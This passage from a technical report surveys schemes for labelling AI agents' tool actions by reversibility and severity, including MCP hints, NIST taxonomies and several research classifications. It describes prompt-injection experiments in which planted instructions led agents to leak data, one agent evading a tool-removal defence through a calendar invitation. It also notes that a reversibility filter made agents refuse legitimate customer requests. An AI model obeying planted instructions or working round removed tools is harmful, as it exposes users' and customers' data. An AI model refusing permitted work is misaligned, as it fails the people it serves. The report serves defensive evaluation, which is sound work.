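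When Hungerford and colleagues wrote in March 2026, no MCP host let users filter tools by their annotations or showed the annotations in approval prompts. The closest equivalent was a read-only mode on GitHub's MCP server, which about 17% of users had turned on. *When Neither Side Confirms* lists OpenAI's Codex CLI as using annotations and LangChain's MCP adapters as not using them.

Uptake has been slow partly because MCP's users want different things. Hungerford and colleagues describe developers of autonomous agents who find that confirmations get in the way and prefer to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Companies adopting agents, however, want more annotations than MCP has.

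### The additions proposed in 2026

By March 2026, contributors had filed five formal proposals for new annotations or closely related features. The most developed, SEP-1913, covers trust and sensitivity and came from GitHub and OpenAI, which had found gaps while running MCP in production. Experimental code for it, described in kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, would let developers declare whether a tool handles health, financial or personal data, or credentials, where its inputs and outputs go, and how severe its outcome could be.

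Fetching a stored password counts as read-only in both MCP and AWS's access levels, so a host that skips confirmation for read-only tools would fetch the password without asking the user. A separate label for credentials would let the host treat that read differently.

*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes letting the host get labels for a specific call before making it. Its example is a tool called manage_files, which can read or delete files depending on its arguments. The developer has to mark the tool as destructive because it can delete files, so a host that follows the label asks for confirmation even before harmless reads. Under the proposal, the host would first send the server the tool's name and the intended arguments. If the action were "read", the server would reply that the call is read-only, and the host could proceed without asking for confirmation.

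The proposal would let a label apply to a specific call rather than to the tool as a whole, as several of the schemes described earlier require. It would also require an extra exchange before the call, and the label would be no more trustworthy than the original annotation because it would still come from the server. One reviewer asked what a host should do if the reply also changed which arguments the tool accepts. The proposal was still a draft in February 2026.

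None of this has reached the specification. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which accompanies the revision of 28 July 2026, lists no changes to the annotations. Two of the changes it lists make the labels more static. The list of tools no longer varies from one connection to another, and servers must now state how long hosts may keep a stored copy. Static labels suit facts that rarely change, such as whether a tool can write at all, but not facts about the current state, such as whether a backup exists. Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, which has entries as recent as October 2026, contains neither tool resolution nor any of the five annotation proposals.

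Contributors have formed an interest group to consider the proposals together. Its charter, published by Model Context Protocol, allows it to make recommendations but not to change the specification. The charter leaves open whether annotations should be able to change between calls, and whether a few well-defined hints are better than a richer vocabulary.

Hungerford and colleagues suggest judging each new annotation partly by whether any host would behave differently because of it. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, had objected to an early draft of one of the proposals on these grounds. The test keeps the vocabulary small and puts usefulness ahead of coverage, since a consequence that no host currently acts on would get no label. Hungerford and colleagues also favour annotations that help a host assess combinations of tools, because a tool for searching email may be harmless until the same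 agent can also send messages to strangers.

### NIST's two taxonomies

NIST had been looking for a shared vocabulary for tools since early 2025, when it and CAISI, its centre for AI standards, held a workshop with about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, released that August, lists seven ways in which participants thought a taxonomy could sort tools:

- Functionality: what actions the tool makes possible.
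- Access: whether it can reach external resources, and whether it can write.
- Risk: how severe the possible harms are, whether effects linger or build up, and whether they are reversible.
- Reliability: whether the tool works, and whether a given model can use it consistently.
- Modality: whether the agent uses it through text, robot commands or some other form.
- Monitoring: how easily people can observe its effects.
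- Autonomy: how far the agent can use it without the user stepping in.

NIST published two taxonomies, one based on function and one on access, and did not choose a single approach as the right one. It noted that a risk-based taxonomy depends on deployment conditions, and left classifying by risk to people who know the deployment. It also noted that access and autonomy may depend on how someone has set up the tool.

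The functional taxonomy groups eleven types of tools under three purposes. Perception covers sensors, such as databases and internet search. Reasoning covers planning, analysis, and managing resources such as memory. Action covers authentication, using a computer's interface, running code, software extensions, physical extensions such as robot arms, and interaction with people or other agents.

NIST designed these types to describe what an agent can do, and they do that well, but they are less useful for classifying the consequences of its actions. Deleting a hospital record and running a throwaway calculation both count as "running code", because that type includes file operations as well as sandboxed code interpreters. A phone call is "human interaction" and a social media post is a "software extension", although both can embarrass a company in public.

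The access taxonomy combines what a tool may do with where it does it. NIST fills each cell with an example of an agent system:

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Answering questions from a chosen set of documents | Using one application's interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted environment | Deep research on the web | Browser use | Full computer use |

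"Trusted" here describes what the agent may encounter. An agent on the open internet may read a page containing malicious instructions, while one that works only with vetted material is less likely to. The distinction helps in judging how likely something is to go wrong, but not much in judging how bad it would be. A private folder and a hospital's record system could both be trusted environments, and a tool with the same limited write access would fall in the same cell for both.

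NIST suggests adding finer grades of write permission and trust, and using them with knowledge of the specific deployment to build a risk taxonomy. Some workshop participants also favoured combining several taxonomies. With this approach, organisations could share a vocabulary for tools' function and access, but each would have to work out its own risks.

### Company and sector schemes

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) tells developers to rate each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, the kind of rating that NIST left to deployers. It suggests basing the rating on whether the tool can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs, and its financial impact. The host can then run extra checks before a high-risk function, or pass the decision to a person.

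The guide leaves developers to decide how to combine the factors, so two teams could reasonably give different ratings to a tool whose effects are irreversible but have little financial impact. Financial harm is the only kind of harm among its suggested factors. The guide handles personal data separately, with a filter on the model's output that wouldn't catch private data an agent sends through a tool.

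OpenAI separately advises human oversight for actions that are sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes, such as making payments and authorising large refunds. The size of a refund depends on the call's arguments, so a single rating for the refund tool can't distinguish large refunds from small ones. A developer could rate the tool high-risk and have someone approve every five-dollar refund, or add a rule about the amount. OpenAI recommends human oversight only until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. That is sensible for deciding when to ask for approval, but it means that a tool can stop needing it even though the consequences of a mistake haven't changed.

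Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, is for organisations that deploy agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, describes it as guidance that recommends technical and non-technical measures. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises its four main dimensions as assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly. These dimensions apply to a whole deployment and don't classify individual actions. The framework can therefore take a hospital's circumstances into account, but a host can't tell from the four dimensions whether to pause a particular deletion.

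The twelve action classes in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, are much more specific. For each deployment, a bank lists the classes its agent may and may not use. The bank can then compare those lists with the permissions in its systems. An agent that may draft a payment (A3) but not release one (A9) shouldn't hold credentials that can release funds, and an auditor can check whether it does.

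Reversibility is the draft's stated organising variable, but the classes aren't strictly ordered by it. Contacting outsiders (A7) is "hard to reverse", yet it ranks below placing a hold or blocking a card (A8), which is "partially reversible". The ranking seems to reflect what matters to a bank as well as what the bank can undo. Regulatory filings (A10) have their own class because of their legal effect, although a software company's agent might never make one.

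Reading data (A1) is the lowest class because, according to a footnote, the draft doesn't cover data leaks and theft through security weaknesses. Six "modifiers" that accompany the agent's autonomy rating partly make up for this omission. One records how sensitive the agent's data is, and can raise the risk of an agent that only reads. Others cover the impact on customers and markets, and how many people the agent affects. The draft also has a rule for groups of agents. If one retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, the bank must record the class of their combined action, since none of them could do it alone.

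The authors think the approach could work outside finance, but say that experts in each field would have to write the details, especially those about the agent's setting. For finance alone, they give what they call a preliminary list of 52 candidate use cases, from retail banking to insurance.

The entries below apply the published definitions to the same four actions to make the differences easier to see. The labels are this report's readings of those definitions, not labels assigned by the schemes themselves.

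| Action | MCP hints | NIST's functional taxonomy | Financial services classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a shared file | Destructive | Action: running code | No obvious class; A5, internal writes, is closest |
| Email a client | Open-world, arguably not destructive | Action: software extension | A7, hard to reverse |
| Read a stored password | Read-only | Perception: sensor | A1, reversibility not applicable |
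| Pay an invoice | Open-world, arguably not destructive | Action: probably software extension | A9, irreversible |

Only the financial classes separate the payment from the email, but the deletion doesn't clearly fit any of them. The deletion is the only action that MCP's hints distinguish from the others. All three schemes put the action involving the password in a class that sounds harmless.

### How many tools have labels?

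In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted the hints that MCP servers provide. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. They left out about half, which had no remote address, because examining those would have meant running unknown software. They asked the other 9,234 for their lists of tools, without calling any. Just over half of these returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291.

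Of all the tools, 74% had at least one of the four hints. But a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and had set all four hints on every one of them, so the researchers also calculated the figures without that publisher.

| Share of tools | All 98,291 tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
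| Destructive hint that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The destructive hint was present on 65.8% of the tools, but most of these were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructive hint that applied, whether true or false, and 3.1%, or roughly 3,000 tools, were marked as destructive. These last two percentages are the most dependable in the census because they barely change when the largest publisher is excluded.

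The 3.1% counts only the tools that developers have marked as destructive, not all the tools that can destroy something. Under MCP's defaults, a host should also treat the 26% with no hints as potentially destructive, which brings the total to at least 29%. A host that follows the defaults will show users many warnings about tools that only look things up, but a host that doesn't will run some tools that delete data without any warning.

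The census also can't show whether the hints are correct, or whether anyone chose them deliberately. The most common combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covered 39.9% of all tools but 7.3% when the researchers excluded the largest publisher, which suggests that this publisher used a template. The results may not hold for servers that failed to respond or that users run on their own machines.

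Even a complete and accurate set of MCP hints would leave out information an agent needs to recover from a mistake. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent booking a trip on a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and then finds that the flight is non-refundable. No MCP hint indicates whether a booking is refundable, how long the offer lasts, or whether the agent could have reserved a seat provisionally.

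A similar problem arises when the confirmation of a payment is lost. An agent that retries might pay twice, a risk that also affects POST requests. An agent that assumes success might leave a bill unpaid, and one that issues a refund without checking might return money that nobody had paid. Some services prevent double payments by accepting a unique key with each payment, which lets them recognise a repeat. The idempotent hint can mark a call as safe to repeat, but it has no place for the key, and no other hint shows the host where to check whether the payment went through.

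Trofimov and Novikov derived eight capabilities that would prevent failures of this kind, and found that MCP's annotations could not fully express any of them. The annotations are therefore less informative than a reversibility class, which at least indicates whether someone can restore the earlier state. A developer can put refund terms in the tool's description, but then the model has to interpret them separately for each tool.

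### Do descriptions match the code?

The written description matters even where hints are present, because the model relies on it to choose a tool and has no access to the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They compared the developer's description of each tool with what its code did, except for the 11.3% of tools that had no description.

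The researchers used a language model as the checker. Since its answer can depend on the question's wording, they asked it once whether the description and code were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, they used a third prompt to weigh the reasons for each.

The checker flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total and 11.2% of those with a description and code to compare. Flagged tools appeared on 35% of the servers, but about 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the flagged tools.

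These percentages may be too high, because sound tools are far more common in the full survey than in the set of real tools used to test the checker. In that test, 96% of the checker's alarms were correct, and it caught 97.5% of the inconsistent tools. The published scores imply that about half of the tools in the test were inconsistent, and that the checker wrongly flagged about 4% of the sound ones. If it made mistakes at the same rates in the full survey, roughly 600 of its 1,907 alarms would be false, and the true share of inconsistent tools would be closer to 8% than 11%.

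About three quarters of the cases involved a tool's main function. The most common type, at 35.4% of all cases, was a description that overstated what the code did. Many of these would only waste an agent's time, but some concerned safeguards. One tool was described as asking for the user's explicit approval before submitting an order to a currency exchange, but its code submitted the order directly. Another was described as running database queries "safely", but it ran any command it received, including ones that changed the data. A host that relied on either description would have classified the call as less consequential than it was.

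The remaining 24.8%, or about 470 tools, had effects that their descriptions didn't mention, such as changing stored data, using a lot of computing resources or sending information elsewhere. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted each tool only under its main problem, and some had both kinds of problem. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. Another, described as saving generated code to a file, also changed the file's permissions so that the computer could run it.

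In the strangest example, a tool that was supposed to repeat a message back to the user also added a secret key from the server's settings. "Read-only" would still have been an accurate hint, since the tool modified nothing.

Not all of these developers meant to deceive anyone. Shi and colleagues point out that descriptions can go out of date as the code changes, or omit behaviour that the developer considered unimportant. A host that trusts only honest developers can therefore still receive inaccurate descriptions. Developers could just as easily forget to update MCP's four hints, but the study compared code only with written descriptions, so the error rate for hints might differ from 9.93%.

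### Labelling tools from outside

Researchers can avoid relying on developers' labels by classifying the tools themselves. Stein sorted 177,436 MCP tools into perception, reasoning and action, classes taken from NIST's functional taxonomy, and found that action tools grew from 27% to 65% of use. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned the classes based on what each server's developers had published about its tools, so the classification still depended on the kind of written descriptions that Shi and colleagues found unreliable in a minority of cases.

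To check the labels, 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools. They chose the same one of the three broad classes as the model for 81% of the tools. Stein also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is good for a label that people have to infer from a short text. Where people and the model chose the same broad class, they also agreed on NIST's narrower type 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.5.

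Agreement was lower on labels for a tool's environment. Stein adapted NIST's access taxonomy to separate tools that work in a constrained setting, such as one company's service, from tools that work in an open one, such as a web browser. Six experts agreed with the model on 72% of servers, but the kappa was only 0.3. People were apparently less consistent in judging how open a tool's setting is than in recognising that a tool acts. This is one comparison with few raters, but the harder label also depends more on deployment.

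Stein classified 36% of published tools as action tools and about half as perception tools. That 36% is nearly three times the share of tools with an applicable destructive hint in the July census. The two studies drew on different collections, so comparing them can't tell us exactly how many labels are missing, but many tools that change things probably have no usable hint about whether the change is destructive.

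Action tools reached 65% of use because people downloaded them more often. The download figures cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and they count installations rather than tool calls. Installing a server also installs all its tools, including any the agent never uses. The figures are therefore better evidence of what developers were trying out than of what agents did.

Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Labels are least informative for these tools. A tool that clicks a mouse can open a menu or empty a bank account, so a cautious developer has to mark it as destructive and open-world, and the host gets the same warning before every click.

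## Can actions be ranked by reversibility and severity?

Reversibility is the most promising common scale for agents' actions because any action can be judged by whether someone could undo it if it turned out to be a mistake. A host that shows the same warning before every mouse click could use this scale to tell the clicks apart. It sorts extremes well, such as reading a file and publishing a secret, but even one research team's own labels conflict for many actions in between. It also can't replace severity, because some permanent changes are trivial and some temporary ones are dangerous.

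### The case for reversibility

People can often agree on whether an action is reversible without agreeing on what is valuable. A hospital and a games company would rate the loss of an hour's data differently, but both could check whether the data was restored. Reversibility is also easier to test than severity, because someone can perform the action on a copy, undo it and compare the result with the original. If a mistake is reversible, nobody has to predict every way it could do harm, as long as someone notices it in time.

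Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, take this argument furthest. They claim that reversibility limits how well any agent can adapt when its user has a change of mind halfway through a task. A more capable model might write a better second email, but it can't unsend the first. They sort actions into four classes:

| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | The action doesn't change the world | Reading a file |
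| Reversible (R) | A further action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable (K) | Nothing restores the earlier state exactly, but a further action leads to an acceptable one | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible (X) | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Settling a financial transaction |

Let exec(*a*) be the change that action *a* makes to the world. An action is reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that

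exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) = id,

where ∘ means performing the right-hand action first and id means no change overall. Suppose the agent has already done something that conflicts with the user's new wishes. If the action was idempotent, there is nothing to undo. If it was reversible, the agent pays the cost of the inverse, which is usually small. If it was compensable, some cost is unavoidable, and if it was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request. All this follows directly from the definitions, so it explains why the classes matter rather than adding a new fact about agents. It does have a practical consequence, which is that a better model can't lower these costs but better tools can. A developer could add a cancellation function, for example, or arrange the work so that irreversible steps come last.

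Zhai and colleagues tested the idea on simulated tasks such as planning an event or arranging a trip. Just after the agent took its first compensable or irreversible step, the user changed the request to contradict that step. Their method went back to the earliest conflicting step, compensated for it, and kept the work before it. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, close to the 3.17 for starting again. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the method still saved steps, but its quality score was only 2.07, about the same as ignoring the user's change (2.08).

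The researchers also varied how many of the tools were compensable or irreversible. When none were, the method came within 0.19 points of an agent that knew the final request from the start. When some were, the gap was 0.44 to 0.77 points, although it didn't grow steadily as these tools became more common. This fits the claim that reversibility limits flexibility. But the researchers assigned a class to every simulated tool in advance, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can classify real tools correctly.

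Two of the definitions also need care. Zhai and colleagues describe idempotent actions as leaving the world unchanged, but their equation requires only that repeating an action changes nothing further. HTTP's DELETE method meets that requirement, so a developer who implemented only the equation would put some deletions in the same class as reading. The definition of a reversible action covers an action that the agent undoes immediately. If a colleague makes a change *b* before the undo, the full sequence is exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*b*) ∘ exec(*a*), and the definition does not guarantee that *b* will survive.

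Several other schemes use nearly the same classes. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate apps through the screen, separates reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions. When a user asks to go back to an earlier point, its interface previews which steps it can restore and which it can't, so that the user doesn't expect "undo" to reverse everything. *POLAR* has reversible, compensable and irreversible bands. These ideas have a common ancestor, so their similarity is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Zhai and colleagues trace their classes to sagas, a method that Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987 for long database transactions, in which each step has a compensating step to run if a later one fails. Work on impact measures instead formalises reversibility through reachability, meaning which states an agent can still get to.

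### Five classes, from R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi turned the idea into a working classifier in November 2026. Their Reversibility Classes add a level between "compensable" and "irreversible" for changes that are difficult but possible to undo.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because no outside state changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
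| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without authorisation |

R1 requires the three conditions described earlier: a complete record of the previous state, a principal who can restore that state alone, and no outsider who has seen the change or acted on it. An audit log often meets only the first. For example, a company might know exactly what a customer's record used to contain, while the agent that overwrote it lacks permission to restore the old version.

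The third condition leads to the scheme's strictest rule, that deliberately delivering content to outsiders is always R4. The sender may be able to delete the message later, but the recipients may already have read it. A company can lower most other classes for its own environment if it records a reason, but it can't lower this one.

Other schemes classify the same email more leniently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* says much the same about a mistaken notification. The schemes differ on what has to be put right. A correction repairs nearly everything that matters if an agent told party guests to arrive at the wrong time, but almost nothing if it sent them somebody's medical history. Each scheme classifies one of these emails correctly and the other wrongly, because the class doesn't depend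 on what the email contains.

When an agent changes a record and the system automatically notifies other people, Waghmare and Sufi classify the action by whether someone can undo the change. A rater who also counted what those people learned would choose a more severe class. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

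R3 isn't purely about reversibility either, although the scheme is meant to measure recovery. It includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical objects, even when they are easy to undo. If an agent removes a colleague's access to a folder by mistake, restoring it may take one click. Asking first is still sensible because the colleague might be locked out an hour before a deadline, but that reason is about severity.

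### Draft labels for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They wrote and checked these draft labels with help from AI. They put 62% of the tools in R0. Of the other 203 tools, which can change something, 115 are in R4 and only 31 are in R1, the class that would let an agent make a change and report it afterwards. These figures are for tools, not for agents' calls, so they don't conflict with Anthropic's finding that under 1% of calls looked irreversible.

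The researchers then compared the drafts with MCP's hints. They converted a read-only hint to R0. For the other tools, they converted open-world to R4, closed-world and destructive to R3, and closed-world and non-destructive to R1. No combination of hints converts to R2, because MCP has no hint for compensation.

The two labels differed for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared, or 24.5%. The hints gave a more serious class than the draft for 85 tools and a less serious one for 33. Most of the agreement came from tools that change nothing. The labels matched for 280 of the 303 tools with a draft label of R0, but for only 83 of the other 178. If a host required approval at R2 and above, the choice of label would change its decision for 61 tools. Using the hints instead of the draft labels would remove the approval requirement for 20 of them and add it for 41.

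None of this shows which label is right, because nobody had verified the drafts. The closest thing to a check was a review of 150 tools by Sufi, one of the paper's two authors. Sufi rated 148 of them and left two unrated for lack of evidence, and 75 of the ratings matched the drafts. The review was not an independent test, because an AI proposed most of the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches, but the pattern of disagreement is still informative.

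| Draft label | Tools rated | Same class | Graver class | Milder class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | – |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | – | 4 |

At the two ends of the scale, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with only 17 of 80 in the three middle classes. Agreement was lowest for R1, where the review kept just one of the 31 draft labels. According to Waghmare and Sufi, the differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could reverse it. A tool's definition doesn't settle either question. Some of the AI's proposals were also simply wrong. For example, it rated a browser search tool as having no effect, missing an option that writes the results to a file.

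The two-person team mostly disagreed on the middle classes, even though having written the scheme and using AI for both the drafts and the review probably made agreement easier. This suggests that the definitions leave a lot to judgement, although independent raters with better information about the environment might agree more often.

### Trying to undo things

The recovery experiments are stronger evidence than the labels because Waghmare and Sufi performed real operations and checked the results. The tests are small and use made-up data. The researchers chose them to check particular claims in the registry, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general.

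In the file experiment described earlier, restoring the snapshot erased a colleague's later work, but it would have passed as a perfect recovery in a check that only compared the file with the original. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of recovery has to measure both whether the mistake is gone and whether other people's later work is still there.

They found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the agent then undid its action by deleting the table. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent started, but the other person's row was gone. Even without a second person, the undo sometimes left traces. When the new table used automatic numbering, SQLite, the database program, created an internal table to keep count, and this remained after the deletion. The leftover table was empty and probably harmless, but it is the kind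 of difference that separates R2 from R1.

Programmers use Git to record successive versions of their files, and each saved version is called a commit. The registry labels the commit tool R1 because a command called a soft reset undoes the commit without changing the files. This worked for ordinary commits but failed when the agent committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work. The soft reset returned the history to its earlier position and left the files as they were, but it didn't restore the markers that record that a merge is in progress. A programmer who didn't notice could make the next commit as an ordinary one, and the history would no longer show that the two lines of work had been joined.

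Timing also affected whether the undo command worked. If another contributor had committed after the agent, the obvious command for removing the latest commit removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's mistake in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, so this was recoverable, but not by the method on which the label was based. A simple check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented the error by refusing to undo anything when it wasn't.

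Some actions were easier to undo than their labels indicated. The registry puts write_query, which changes data in SQLite, in R4. The database finalises each change before the tool returns, so the usual rollback command has nothing to cancel. But when the researchers saved the old values first, they could write them back, even after somebody had edited a different row. If somebody had since edited the same row, their procedure left it alone. Whether the same change made with the same tool could be undone therefore depended on whether anyone had prepared for a mistake.

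Preparation also mattered in the browser tests described earlier, where recovery could depend more on the design of the web page than on the browser. If the page saved every keystroke on the user's computer, Chromium, Firefox and Safari all recovered the full draft. If it had saved only an early version, Chromium and Firefox still recovered the full draft by reopening the tab, but Safari recovered only the early version.

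| How the page stores the draft | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, ordinary text box | Full draft | Nothing |
| Saves only the first edit | Full draft | First edit |
| Saves every keystroke | Full draft | Full draft |
| Not at all, rich text editor | Nothing | Nothing |

The table shows results for reopening a closed tab. When the researchers instead typed the page's address into a new tab, every browser lost unsaved drafts. They operated Safari by hand through its normal menus and the other two through automation, so the browsers may not explain the whole difference. The registry gives closing a tab a single label, R3. To label it correctly, a host would have to know the browser, how the page stores text and how the user would try to recover the draft.

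### Does a reversibility score lead to better decisions?

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two existing benchmarks to see which calls different rules would have paused. The agent was not attacked in 1,209 of the runs. The other 949 contained planted malicious instructions, and the attack succeeded in 47 of them. The researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

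| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in the 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treating web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The full system caught every attack action, with nine more pauses than the crude rule of pausing every write. The improvement came from how it handled web visits. A web address can carry data to whoever runs the site, so the system treated a web visit as a possible leak once the agent had read something. Without that rule, in the last row, the five classes caught no more attacks than pausing every write and needed only four fewer pauses.

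Using the classes to let agents make restorable changes freely removed only one pause from the harmless runs in a simulation. The host saved a private copy of a file before the agent added to it, which qualified the change as R1. Restoring the copies undid all 15 eligible edits exactly. The recordings contained few edits of this kind, and a coding agent that edits files all day might benefit more.

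*POLAR* gives a second test, with a numerical score. For each proposed sequence of calls, the system looks for steps that would undo it. A step with an exact inverse scores up to 1, depending on how confident the person who described the tool was. A step that needs compensation scores less, in proportion to the assumed loss. A permanent change or an outside side effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets its lowest step's score:

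*φ*(sequence) = min over steps *u* of *φ*(*u*).

The overall score is the minimum of the step scores, so steps scoring 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.5, and the system refuses anything below 0.80. Harmless steps therefore can't offset a single irreversible one, but a trivial irreversible step scores the same 0 as a disastrous one.

The researchers tried this on six models in simulated customer service. For an airline, average task scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. For a shop, scores fell for five of the six models. Overall, scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. One possible reason for the falls is that customers often want changes that are hard to reverse, such as a return or a cancellation, and an agent that refuses them hasn't done its job. Task scores don't measure how much harm the refusals prevented, so some of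 the lost performance may have been worth it. But the results give little support to refusing actions on reversibility alone.

### When reversibility and severity disagree

Harry Owiredu-Ashley's Action-Graded Severity Scale, from *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades what an agent did after someone attacked it with planted instructions. The scale combines reversibility with two other properties.

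| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect |
| L1 | A control blocked the harmful action |
| L2 | A reversible action affected only the user |
| L3 | An irreversible action affected only the user |
| L4 | The effect reached another party or something shared |
| L5 | Someone gained access or new powers |
| L6 | Two or more harmful actions, of rising severity |

The properties have a fixed order of priority. An action that gives away access is L5, regardless of its other properties. Any other action that reaches another party is L4. Reversibility only decides between L2 and L3.

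This can reverse a ranking based on reversibility alone. Suppose planted instructions trick an office agent into inviting an outsider to a calendar event whose title contains a customer's bank details, and into deleting an old lunch menu from a drive that keeps no earlier versions.

| | Invitation with bank details | Deleted lunch menu |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system restore its earlier state? | Yes, by deleting the event | No |
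| Severity level | L4 | L3 |
| Reversibility Class | R4, disclosure | R4, unrecoverable destruction |
| Likely harm | Fraud against the customer | Almost none |

The simple test in the first row ranks the deletion as worse. The severity scale ranks the invitation as worse, which is surely right here. The Reversibility Classes, applied from their definitions, can't separate the two. Suppose the invitation instead proposed lunch and the deleted file was the only copy of a signed contract. Every label in the table except the likely harm would stay the same, so the severity scale would still rank the invitation as worse, which would now be wrong.

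Anyone who combines several properties into a single rank has to decide how to weigh them against each other. On the severity scale, even a permanent loss to the user cannot outrank a minor effect on somebody else. That order may suit a security team concerned with leaks, but a novelist who has lost their only manuscript would probably choose a different one.

The scale revealed things that a count of successful attacks missed. Owiredu-Ashley scored 410 runs by four models in AgentDojo's simulated office, which has email, calendar and file tools. For GPT-4o mini, removing dangerous tools, such as the one for sending email, cut the recorded attack success rate from 40% to zero. But in one of the 55 runs without those tools, the agent still got the message to the attacker through a calendar invitation, which wasn't counted because the benchmark checked only for an email.

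Another defence marked untrusted text so that the model could recognise it. The success rate of attacks on GPT-4o mini fell from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three out of 50. That increase is too small to show that the defence made the worst outcomes more likely, but a reader who saw only the success rate would have had no reason to suspect it.

Three AI models also graded 188 of the runs from a plain description of each step, but no people rated the runs. The models' Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91. This is the highest agreement reported for any scheme in this section, but the sample made high agreement fairly easy. By the published counts, 94 of the runs were L0 and 79 were L4, so the models mostly had to tell harmless runs from ones where something reached an outsider. Only three of the runs were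 L6, and all three models graded them L4.

The scale's seven levels can carry over unchanged to a new environment, but someone has to work out again which level each tool belongs to. Owiredu-Ashley counted adding text to a file as irreversible because AgentDojo's drive keeps no earlier versions, and notes that the same action would be reversible on a drive that does.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a shorter scale with three tiers. The lowest covers reversible changes that stay with the user, such as a draft. The middle tier covers deletions and anything that leaves the user, and the highest covers money and credentials. A fixed table assigns each tool call its tier, so raters can't disagree, but a refundable purchase always ranks above a permanent deletion. The tier made little difference to whether the agents tested followed instructions from someone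 other than the task's author. Averaged over 16 models, they followed 46% of such instructions in the lowest tier and 45% in the highest.

### Keeping six kinds of risk apart

A scheme can avoid awkward trade-offs by not giving each action a single rank. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) describes an action's risk along six dimensions, one of which is reversibility.

| Dimension | What it measures | Lower and higher risk |
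|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | How harmful the direct output is | A scheduling error; leaked passwords |
| Scale | How many people or things the action touches | One recipient; every employee |
| Target susceptibility | How sensitive or defenceless the target is | Operating logs; health records |
| System dependency | How much else relies on the target | A personal draft; a company-wide template |
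| Oversight | Whether anyone can stop the action beforehand | A required confirmation; none |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can restore the target afterwards | A recoverable deletion; a public leak |

The researchers wrote rules for borderline cases. For example, permanently deleting unimportant cache files is high-risk for reversibility and low-risk for target susceptibility. The lunch menu would be rated the same way, without anyone having to decide whether it was worse than something else.

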